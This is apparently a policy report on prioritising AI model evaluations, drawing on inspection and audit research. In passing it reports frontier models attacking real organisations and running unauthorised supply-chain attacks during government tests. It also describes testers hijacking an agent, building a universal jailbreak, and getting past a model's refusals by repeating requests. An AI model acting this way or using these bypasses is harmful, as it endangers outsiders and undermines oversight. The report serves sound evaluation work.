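The risk an AI model poses and the effect of scrutinizing it can differ much more than they do for factories. A factory inspector can nearly always get something fixed, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. This makes it more important to consider the effect of scrutiny separately from risk. An evaluation body that studies 15 models a year can't estimate that effect from thousands of lotteries, so it should rely on a few facts that are easy to see in advance, such as whether the developer has released the model and how much testing others have done.

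### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the value of inspectors' judgement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants. The regulator had to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance at these plants rose only slightly.

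This could mean that inspections do little good, or that the extra ones went to the wrong plants. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself, which points to the second explanation. To separate the two, the researchers built a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects the largest reduction in pollution. They estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment. In the estimated model, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten.

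Duflo and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the regulator gave up its discretion. The inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. It did so with poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have cut emissions further.

OSHA's random inspections seem to have done more good than Gujarat's, probably because OSHA picked from workplaces that already had high injury rates rather than from all workplaces.

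The Gujarat result is a good argument for letting an evaluation body's staff overrule a formula. Staff may know that a developer is about to make a decision, or that it took less than a day to fix the last fault they reported. However, the threefold gain comes from a model that assumes the regulator tries to reduce pollution as much as it can. Staff who used their discretion to avoid awkward developers would not achieve that gain, so the body should require a written reason for each departure from the formula.

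### What a test result is worth

Economists call the benefit of learning something before making a decision the value of information. For a test of an AI model, it is roughly:

value of a test = (chance that the result changes a decision × harm then avoided) − cost of the test

Suppose a developer plans to release a model. A test has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault the developer has missed, and if it does, there is a 50% chance that the developer will fix it, so the test has a 10% chance of changing the outcome. If the fix would avoid 300 units of harm and testing costs the equivalent of 10 units, the test has an expected benefit of 30 units and a net value of 20. If the developer would have found and fixed the fault anyway, or would ignore the report and nobody else could act on it, the net value is -10 units, even though the model is just as dangerous. A fuller calculation would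 also subtract the harm that mistaken results can do, such as delaying a safe and useful model.

The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it concentrated on fields where government has special expertise, such as national security, and tried not to duplicate other testers' work. Both choices make it more likely to find something others don't already know. It also planned to define in advance which results would put a model above a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger action. Any evaluation body can similarly write down, before it starts a test, who would act differently after a bad result, and how. If its staff can't think of anyone, they should probably test something else.

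Tests take staff time and may also put outsiders at risk. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AISI. In October, AISI described how it had changed the security of its dangerous-capability tests and said that more work remained. Until that work is complete, the risk to outsiders is a reason not to run the riskiest tests on models where the result is unlikely to matter.

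### Whose decision could change

Developers have the most options, because they can retrain a model, strengthen its safeguards, restrict access or delay its release. In several documented cases, government testers found faults that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a web browser on someone's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

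Anthropic gives a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers developed a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's systems did not detect, and the company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. Beaumont (2025), the UK institute's director, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's work with the two companies on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

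All three accounts come from organisations with an interest in showing that the arrangement works, and neither side has much reason to publicise a warning that a developer ignored. The accounts are good evidence that testing can lead to fixes, but they don't show how often it does. An evaluation body could find out by recording what each developer did after each report, and when.

The evidence that government tests delay releases is much weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that tests had revealed worrying autonomous behaviour. On 28 September, the UK's AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model,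 carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. This finding concerns similar behaviour, but OpenAI presented the decision as its own. There were also reports that month that AISI would not get access to OpenAI's new models, which makes it less likely that an AISI test caused the delay.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A month earlier, the UK institute had published its analysis of an unauthorised attack by another Anthropic model. The analysis may have influenced the company, but there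 is no direct evidence that it did. An evaluation body should therefore expect its reports to lead to fixes much more often than to delays.

Governments can also act on test results by preparing for an attack, changing export rules or, in the EU, forcing a developer to respond. Beaumont says the UK institute ran exercises and briefings to help officials plan for new capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Reassuring results can also be useful, for example to an official considering emergency measures. After testing Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with CAISI, the institute reported that the model's cyber abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. These effects are hard to document because officials seldom explain which briefing changed their minds.

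Network defenders, the people who protect computer systems from attack, matter most when the developer can no longer do much. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British government departments used frontier models to find hundreds of weaknesses in their systems, which they then patched. This is evidence that defenders can use the same abilities that worry testers, though the departments were not evaluating the models. If a test finds that an open-weight model can exploit a particular kind of weakness, defenders can look for that weakness in their own networks before attackers do.

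Scientists who build specialised tools might also act on evaluation findings. AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works well as a safeguard, though retraining can undo it. A research group that has never considered misuse could apply this finding before it releases its next model. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to a tool achieves less, and so does testing it.

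### The six models again

The six invented models had risk scores from 4 to 20. The next table multiplies each score by an assumed chance that examining the model would change something. Because the scores came from ordinal grades, the last column applies the same chances to the expected-harm figures.

| Model | Score | Chance of a change | Score × chance | Expected harm × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
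| B: poorly documented flagship | 20 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 240 |
| D: internal-only model | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 60 |
| C: open-weight model near the frontier | 16 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8 |
| E: narrow biology tool | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| A: well-tested flagship | 15 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 40 |
| F: small firm's modified model | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

Scrutiny has a low chance of changing the outcome for A, because others have already tested it thoroughly, and for C, because nobody can withdraw it. F's developer is careless and may ignore a report. The chance is higher for B and D because outsiders know little about them and their developers can still change them. It is highest for E because few people have considered how someone might misuse it and its developers could take simple precautions.

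D rises from fourth place to second, and E from last to joint third. A falls from third to fifth. These chances are guesses, so it is worth checking how much the order depends on them.

B's first place is the safest conclusion, because B would still be at least joint first if any one of the chances were wrong by a factor of two, and it leads by a wide margin in the last column. F would stay last under the same changes. With the expected-harm figures, F would be last even if an examination were certain to change something.

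D is second in both columns, but its place is less secure. A would tie with D in the first column if A's chance doubled to 0.2, and C or E would overtake D if theirs doubled. D's chance of 0.3 also assumes that the developer gives the testers access. If the chance of that is only one in three, D's overall chance is 0.1, and it drops to fifth in the first column and third in the second. But asking takes very little effort, so the body should ask about D early and plan the tests only if the developer agrees.

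The order of A, C and E is not worth defending. They are almost tied in the first column, but in the second, A is five times as valuable to examine as C and ten times as valuable as E. The table also assumes that a change would prevent the same share of the harm for every model. This probably overstates the value of examining C, because defenders can patch some systems but can't stop people from using C.

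The table leaves out the resources each evaluation needs. When staff time is the main limit, a body should compare the benefit per week of work. If B needs six weeks and E needs one, B's 6.0 comes to 1.0 a week and E ranks first with 1.6. With the expected-harm figures, B would still be ahead, by 40 to 4. A quick test of E could therefore fit between larger projects, but there is little reason to postpone B for it.

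### Developers that ignore the results

This method ranks a developer lower if it never acts on test results, because testing it is less likely to change anything. The most stubborn companies would then get the least scrutiny. This is a practical concern, because *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model to the UK institute for the second time in a month.

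Suppose B's developer announces that it will ignore outside testers, and the body cuts the chance of a change from 0.3 to 0.05. B's result falls from 6.0 to 1.0, which moves it from first place to fifth, and the developer has avoided scrutiny just by making an announcement. But the new estimate leaves out others who could act. If there is also a 20% chance that a government, a large customer or network defenders would respond, the combined chance is 24% and B's result is 4.8, which keeps it in first place. They might prevent less of the harm than the developer could, but B's result would have to fall by more than a third to put it behind D.

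The body can also vary how it reports its findings. A private report is best for a developer that fixes faults quickly, because publicity would help attackers before the fix. If a developer doesn't respond, the body can warn the government or publish its conclusions without the details of the attack. It can test a released model without the developer's help, using the same public access as any customer, though it will learn less.

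Scrutiny can also affect how developers behave before anyone examines them. In the OSHA study, workplaces just above the cut-off for a target list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between the two sides. This seems to count against such an effect, but OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on a list, so their managers had little to react to. The few leading AI developers closely follow what evaluation bodies do, so they would soon notice if refusing to cooperate reduced the attention they got.

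An evaluation body should therefore never lower a developer's priority because of its attitude alone. It can lower a model's priority because of physical facts, such as public weights, that don't result from a developer's refusal to cooperate. The objection still partly holds for unreleased models, which nobody can test without permission. Setting aside weeks of staff time for such a model would achieve nothing, but the body can keep asking for access and tell the government that it has been refused.

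### Following the frontier

Model A comes fifth in the first column of the table because another test would probably not change its release. But a body that stopped testing well-run flagships would soon lose track of what the best models can do. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network in which a model attempts a long attack. Even if this result changes nothing about either model, defenders learn that they need to prepare for attackers with this ability.

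Results like this can also give defenders advance notice. Leading open-weight models were recently four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If that gap persists, a test of today's best closed model indicates the cyber ability of models that anyone will be able to download in about half a year, without safeguards the developer can enforce. A bank or hospital could use those months to replace its most vulnerable software.

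Detecting a trend requires regular measurements, including of models unlikely to cause concern. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. It could not have detected the acceleration by testing only the models whose release it hoped to influence. AISI also runs its automated tests on publicly available models from time to time, which gives it a baseline for telling whether a new model's result is unusual.

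This is consistent with the formula, because tracking gets its value from decisions that defenders and governments make later. But those decisions are too distant to estimate for each test. It is simpler to give every frontier model the same inexpensive automated tests, whatever its rank, and allocate the expensive work by the chance that scrutiny would change the outcome. Model A would then get a few days of computer time, and Model B would get the red team.

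Tracking helps only the people who see the results. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported, so hospitals, banks and software companies can no longer learn from its tests unless the government shares the findings. The case for CAISI testing a model like A now depends almost entirely on what officials do with the result.

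## Models and developers with low scores

An evaluation body that ranks its list by risk and by the likely effect of scrutiny will still not examine most of the list closely. If the UK institute listed 100 models and studied 15 in a year, the other 85 would get a quick test at most. Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, whose 2010 article explained why risk scores are too narrow a guide, wrote two more articles in 2012 about what regulators should do with the rest, both titled *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low*.

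### Why low risks still need attention

Low-risk businesses make up most of the population in nearly every regulated field, so their small risks can add up to a large one. Several hundred leaking septic tanks in one valley can ruin a river that a single tank would barely affect. Suppose an evaluation body ranks 100 models and studies only the top 15. If each of those 15 has a 5% chance of contributing to a serious incident in a year, and each of the other 85 has a 1% chance, the expected number of incidents is 0.75 from the top 15 and 0.85 from the rest. More than half of the expected incidents then come from models the body doesn't study, even though it ranked every model correctly.

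Low risks can also grow. A small firm may expand, change its process, or become careless because no inspector has visited for years. Some low scores are wrong from the start. Black and Baldwin add that the public may care a great deal about matters a regulator ranks low, and will blame the regulator for ignoring them.

A business can get a low risk score because its activities are inherently low-risk or because its managers control the risks well. A village bakery can't do much harm even if the owner is careless. A well-run chemical works might get the same score, but it could become dangerous within months if the company cut its maintenance budget. A regulator can therefore leave the bakery alone for a long time, but it needs to know that the controls at the chemical works are still in place.

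When a risk score gives developers credit for safeguards, a weak model with no safeguards can get the same score as a strong model with excellent ones. Only the strong model becomes dangerous if its safeguards fail, so an evaluation body should record two risk estimates for each model, one with the developer's safeguards and one without them.

Black and Baldwin collected the cheaper tools that regulators use in place of full inspections. Most of them have a plausible equivalent in AI evaluation:

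| Tool | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|
| Registration and simple general rules | A short public record for each listed model |
| Advice and information campaigns | Published guidance on safeguards for small developers |
| Self-assessment | A standard test that developers run and report |
| Themed inspections | One kind of fault, checked across many developers |
| Checks by third parties | Tests by universities or private laboratories |
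| Complaints and tips | A channel for incident reports |

The second of the 2012 articles proposes choosing among such tools according to the kind of risk and the business's motivation and ability to comply. Advice helps an owner who wants to comply but doesn't know how, but not one who knowingly ignores the rules, so the regulator must keep some chance of a real inspection. Low scorers' motivation is hard to judge because a regulator learns about motivation mainly by meeting people, and it seldom meets low scorers.

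### Horsemeat in European beef

In January 2013, the Food Safety Authority of Ireland reported finding horse DNA in 10 of 27 beef burger products. Most contained only traces, but in one Tesco burger, horsemeat made up 29% of the beef content. The following month, tests showed that the meat in some samples of Findus beef lasagne was entirely horse. Tests across the European Union that spring found horse DNA in 193 of 4,144 samples of products labelled as beef, or nearly 5%.

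Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the horsemeat sold as beef, which helps explain why British authorities missed the fraud. Councils enforce hygiene rules, which protect health, and standards for composition and labelling, which mostly protect customers from being cheated. Hygiene took priority in inspections. Councils sent fewer samples to laboratories as budgets shrank, and the authorities had not systematically checked beef products for horse for about a decade. In 2010, the government also moved responsibility for food composition in England from the Food Standards Agency to the environment ministry, which left both unsure who was in charge when the scandal broke.

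The government asked Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, to find out what had gone wrong. The Elliott Review, completed in 2014, describes a shrinking network of public laboratories and an industry that audited its suppliers for hygiene but gave little thought to fraud. He recommended a specialist unit to investigate food crime and a way for companies to share suspicions confidentially.

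The low priority looks about right if illness is the only harm that counts, but British sales of frozen burgers fell by 43% within weeks, so the damage to public trust was far greater than a health-based score would predict. Fraud also undermines an assumption behind the health estimate, because someone who sells horse as beef has hidden where the meat came from, and nobody can tell what drugs the animal received. EU countries tested horse carcasses for phenylbutazone, a painkiller banned from the food chain, and 16 of 3,115 tests were positive.

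Criminals who know which AI models get the least scrutiny can choose those, and a gang that writes scam messages doesn't need the most capable model. A body that scores only catastrophic risks will give less capable models a low score, which is correct for its purpose. Another body then has to cover fraud, and both need to know which of them is doing it.

### When fewer inspections do little harm

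There is decent evidence that inspectors can visit some places less often. Bruce Newbold and colleagues reported in 2008 on an experiment in Hamilton, Ontario, that assigned restaurants to three, four or five inspections a year. They found no significant difference in how well the restaurants followed the rules. The extra random visits in Gujarat also achieved little.

OSHA's inspections of American workplaces suggest how much a regulator gives up when it skips a low-risk site. The workplaces on OSHA's primary list had more than five times the average injury rate. If an inspection reduces injuries by the same percentage everywhere, inspecting an average workplace of the same size would prevent about 0.4 serious injuries over five years, compared with 2.4 at a workplace on the list. Preventing those 0.4 injuries would be worth roughly $22,000, more than six times the cost of the inspection.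 OSHA is right to inspect high-risk workplaces first, but inspecting low-risk ones would also be worthwhile.

These results come from places that inspectors already knew and whose risks changed slowly. AI models seldom meet either condition, since most low-scoring models have never been thoroughly tested and their abilities depend on what users connect them to. The Canadian experiment also compared three visits with five, so it can't show what happens with none.

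### Which models and developers will score low

Small developers usually score low because they have few users and less capable models. Many build on an open-weight model that a larger company published, so the risk they pose can jump in a day if they switch to a stronger one. Retraining the model may also remove the original developer's safeguards. Most of these firms probably don't want to cause harm and have no safety staff, so they are good candidates for advice and self-assessment. AISI has released its testing framework, Inspect, and parts of the research software behind its evaluations, so a small firm can run some of the same tests itself.

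Older models score low because newer ones have overtaken them. But users keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its release, such as giving it a web browser or running it in better agent software. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they examined improved performance as much as using at least five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than twenty times. Most cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A score from release day will therefore understate what the model can do two years later.

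Narrow biology models score low, as the invented Model E did, because few people have the skill to misuse them. Most of their developers have done little to reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. General AI agents are likely to reduce the skill needed to misuse these tools. If an agent can operate a protein-design tool for a novice, the tool's risk rises even though the tool hasn't changed. A body should therefore reconsider every biology tool on its list when a general model becomes much better at laboratory planning or scientific coding.

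The largest low-scoring group is probably open-weight models behind the frontier. Their scores depend on how far behind they are, which evaluators have measured for hacking ability.

### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

The most detailed measurement comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI chose two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, and the hardest call for ten or more years of cybersecurity experience.

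AISI also tested them on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI measured a model's lag by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. These results give the lag of four to seven months, which is narrower than the one AISI measured in 2025. In its own assessment, CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 was well below the strongest closed American models, though probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release.

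The figure is for the best open model, and others can be much further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks. On the range it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI puts less weight on the range results because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

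Safeguards made almost no difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

Price may matter as much as the lag. One full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help little against a target the weaker model can never breach, but they could do a lot of damage if spread across thousands of badly defended targets. Ranking models by peak ability does not account for this cumulative risk.

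### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together before the planned weight release and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of turning a vulnerability into a working attack, up to running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

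| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities turned into full attacks | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, since the institutes' text doesn't state it. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would get weaker performance from them than the table shows. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

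Kimi K3 looks like a low scorer on these averages, but it completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it initial access. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, but this difference may matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 20 of them would give an 88% chance of at least one success. With only one success in ten attempts, however, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The test network also has no defenders, while a real company might notice the first failed attempt.

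The result also becomes outdated quickly. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed The Last Ones before Anthropic's Mythos Preview did in April. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, though not reliably. An evaluation body that tracks only average scores would see a wide gap and miss how soon a lagging model could sometimes complete the same task.

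The test's publishers acknowledge that it has weaknesses. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only some of their usual tests, so CAISI's overall estimate of the model's cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

Kimi K3 was stronger on general benchmarks than in hacking. The Decoder suggests this is because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of doing this. The explanation is plausible, but the joint test can't confirm it. Whatever the cause, a general benchmark would have been a poor guide to Kimi K3's hacking score. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since the start of the year. That is at the short end of AISI's range for how far they trail in hacking.

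### What has changed since July

Two later measurements gave a similar lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cyber ability and found that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It released the weights in November. AISI then reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Measured from June to the release of the weights, the lag was about five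 months.

Moonshot's curbs may have weakened the model, but it still became the first open-weight model to reach that level. An evaluation body would have been wrong to lower the model's score because of the announcement. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

A steady lag means that open-weight models are improving as fast as closed ones. The hardest of AISI's ranges, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route. With their cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could do the same in the first half of 2027. Whether that is enough warning depends on the defender. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware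 gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. According to the same article, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's models, so a lagging model can be useful to defenders too.

Evaluation bodies should stop scoring open-weight models only by their distance from the frontier, because a model that trails by six months can still be more dangerous than any that existed a year ago. They should also copy AISI's method of choosing which open-weight models to test. AISI tests the one that is likely to be most capable, and if that model can't carry out an attack, the others probably can't either. This saves a lot of work, provided that the body identifies the most capable model separately for each kind of harm, since the open-weight model that is best at hacking may have little knowledge of biological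 viruses.

### A simulation of supervision policies

An evaluation body will notice low-scored models mostly through reports from users, researchers and companies. If it is busy, it has to rank these reports too, and the ranking can create its own blind spots. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated this problem in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*.

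Each simulated month, reports arrive at random from three sources: an average of 25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing events and 5 from experts. Each report gets a type of risk, such as privacy or security, and three numbers drawn from distributions that depend on its source:

- the cost of dealing with it
- its accessibility, from 0 to 1, meaning how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it
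- its potential damage, which is small for most reports and enormous for a few

Users' reports tend to be cheap to handle and easy to run into but not very harmful. Experts' reports tend to be the opposite, and cost about five times as much on average. The simulation then calculates a priority:

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

The logarithm keeps extreme cases from dominating. A user's report with accessibility 0.7 and damage 100 gets a priority of 4.3, and an expert's report with accessibility 0.3 and damage 1,000 gets 5.7.

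The supervisor watches for three months to learn how much work arrives, and has the capacity to handle half of it. It then follows one of four policies for a year: take reports in order of arrival, pick them at random, take the highest priorities first, or weigh priority against variety to cover more types of risk. Cebrian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times. The table's last column divides the average damage by the average cost to show how much potential damage each policy addressed per unit of work.

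| Policy | Average potential damage | Average cost | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Both policies that used priorities addressed about twice as much potential damage as picking at random. Adding variety reduced that benefit by only about 5% while covering more types of risk. But a handful of extreme reports strongly affect these averages, so the small difference between those two policies may not be reliable.

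Both priority-based policies favoured reports from experts and testing events over those from ordinary users. Cebrian and colleagues then added two feedback loops. In the first, people report more when the supervisor deals with a larger share of their reports, and less when it ignores them. The second makes each type of risk rarer when the supervisor acts on it and lets it return when the supervisor doesn't. Over time, experts reported more and everyone else less. Security and alignment problems declined, while problems with content moderation and user experience came back. With fewer reports from ordinary users, the supervisor could wrongly conclude that they had few problems.

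The simulation shows how such a spiral could happen, but it isn't evidence that one has. The researchers chose the numbers to resemble those in earlier studies of reporting. They assumed that users' reports involve less damage, so a priority rule was bound to neglect those reports. They also assumed that experts never report privacy problems or bias, which makes the sources differ more than they do in reality.

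The paper tested its priority rule on WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, treating the 152,296 conversations that contained toxic content as if they were risk reports. It used software that rates offensive language to estimate both the potential damage and the cost, and the number of turns in a conversation to represent accessibility. It compared only two rules, taking cases in order of arrival and taking the highest priority first, and found that the priority rule dealt with high-priority cases earlier. This shows that the rule works as designed on a large and messy dataset, but not whether supervisors would neglect real users, because nobody in WildChat was reporting anything to a supervisor.

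The paper's formula for the priority policy picks the set of reports with the highest total priority that fits within the budget. That would favour many reports that each take little work, yet the average work per report went up, so the simulation probably took reports in order of priority instead. A body that ranked reports by priority per hour of work would deal with more of them, and more of those would come from users. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that their models are simplified and call for data from real supervisors. An evaluation body could provide some by recording who sent each report and whether anyone acted on it.

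### Coverage that a small body can afford

The cheapest way to guard against wrongly low scores is to run the automated tests used on frontier models on every model on the list. AISI's July figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Short tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time cost $15.17 each with Opus and $6.12 with GLM. Harder tasks cost more. If the average were five times the Opus figure, all 70 tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $6,200 per model, or $620,000 for 100 models. That is less than 1% of AISI's annual budget and about 6% of CAISI's. Many of the low-scoring models would cost far less to run than Opus.

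Staff time would cost more than computing. Someone has to get each model running and read enough of the records to see whether it cheated or failed for a trivial reason. AISI has published two free tools that should help. One stops a test when the result is precise enough and uses the saved computing where results are still uncertain. The other, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to read closely. A body could also read only the records of models that scored much higher or lower than expected, plus those of a few models chosen at random.

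Automated tests won't detect a developer's poor security or a kind of harm that nobody has written a test for, so the body also needs incident reports, and it should expect many. An OECD monitor counted about 20 AI incidents a month worldwide in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023, as Cebrian and colleagues note, though many didn't involve general-purpose models. Judging by the simulation, the body should set aside a fixed share of staff time, perhaps a fifth, for low-ranked reports and spread it across types of risk. Replying to every report would take little effort and might keep people reporting. Staff should look for patterns before ranking reports. Thirty minor complaints about thirty small companies may all come from one open-weight model that the companies share, in which case the body should test that model.

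National institutes could divide the low-scored models between them. They already cooperate on more prominent models, such as Kimi K3, and in 2026 the British institute agreed to work more closely with its counterparts in Germany and Australia. An international network of such bodies met in Seoul in July to work on common methods. If ten institutes each tested 12 models from a shared list of 100, they could cover the whole list and test 20 models twice. The repeated tests would reveal differences between the institutes' testing teams.

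Sharing would be easiest for open-weight models, because no institute needs a developer's permission to test them or to pass on what it finds. Sharing is harder for closed models, since a developer may have given one institute access on condition that it keeps the results private. The institutes could still exchange lists of the models they have tested and when, so that they all know which models none of them has examined.

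## Random and unannounced checks

Automated tests will miss some serious flaws in low-scored models, but an evaluation body can't study all of those models closely, and their scores give it little reason to prefer one to another. It can pick a few at random. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, advised British regulators to do this with businesses. He wanted every risk assessment to include "a small element of random inspection", both to test whether the assessment is right and to ensure that a business tempted to break the law knows an inspector could come. He didn't say how small the element should be, and the advice is in tension with his recommendation that no inspection should take place without a reason. The right amount of random inspection depends on whether the regulator mainly wants to test its risk assessment or deter violations.

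### What random tax audits have found

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, aims most of its audits at returns that look likely to yield more tax. Since tax year 2001, it has also run a research programme that selects thousands of returns at random, which examiners check almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to fit the formula that scores everyone else's returns. It doesn't use targeted audits to fit that formula, which avoids the selective labels problem.

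GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the random audits found people misreport about 1% of their income when someone else, such as an employer, also reports most of it to the IRS. They misreport about 55% when there is little or no outside reporting. An evaluation body could reasonably expect a similar pattern among AI developers, and check most often the claims that outsiders can't see evidence for.

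Random selection doesn't improve the audits themselves. Examiners differ in skill, so the IRS compares their results and estimates what the best of them would have found on every return. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of what individuals under-reported from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. If the adjustment is right, even these thorough audits miss nearly half of the under-reporting. IRS officials told GAO that the adjustment could be too high or too low. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed some of the same returns as the usual examiners and generally identified different problems.

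The programme has also shrunk, from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS drew only 1,500 of those 4,000 from across the whole population and chose the other 2,500 because a model predicted a large tax change. It adopted this design before it had full results from a trial comparing it with the old one, and wrote an evaluation plan only in October 2024, after GAO recommended one. Random audits are easy to cut because each brings in less money than a targeted one, and no one will be embarrassed for years by a score that slowly becomes less accurate for lack of good data. An evaluation body would be tempted to cut random checks whenever a major model came out, so it should fix their share at the start of the year.

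### Combining random and targeted selection

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether the same audits could both collect unpaid tax and measure how much was missing. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. In each simulated year, a selection method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and the results became available a year later.

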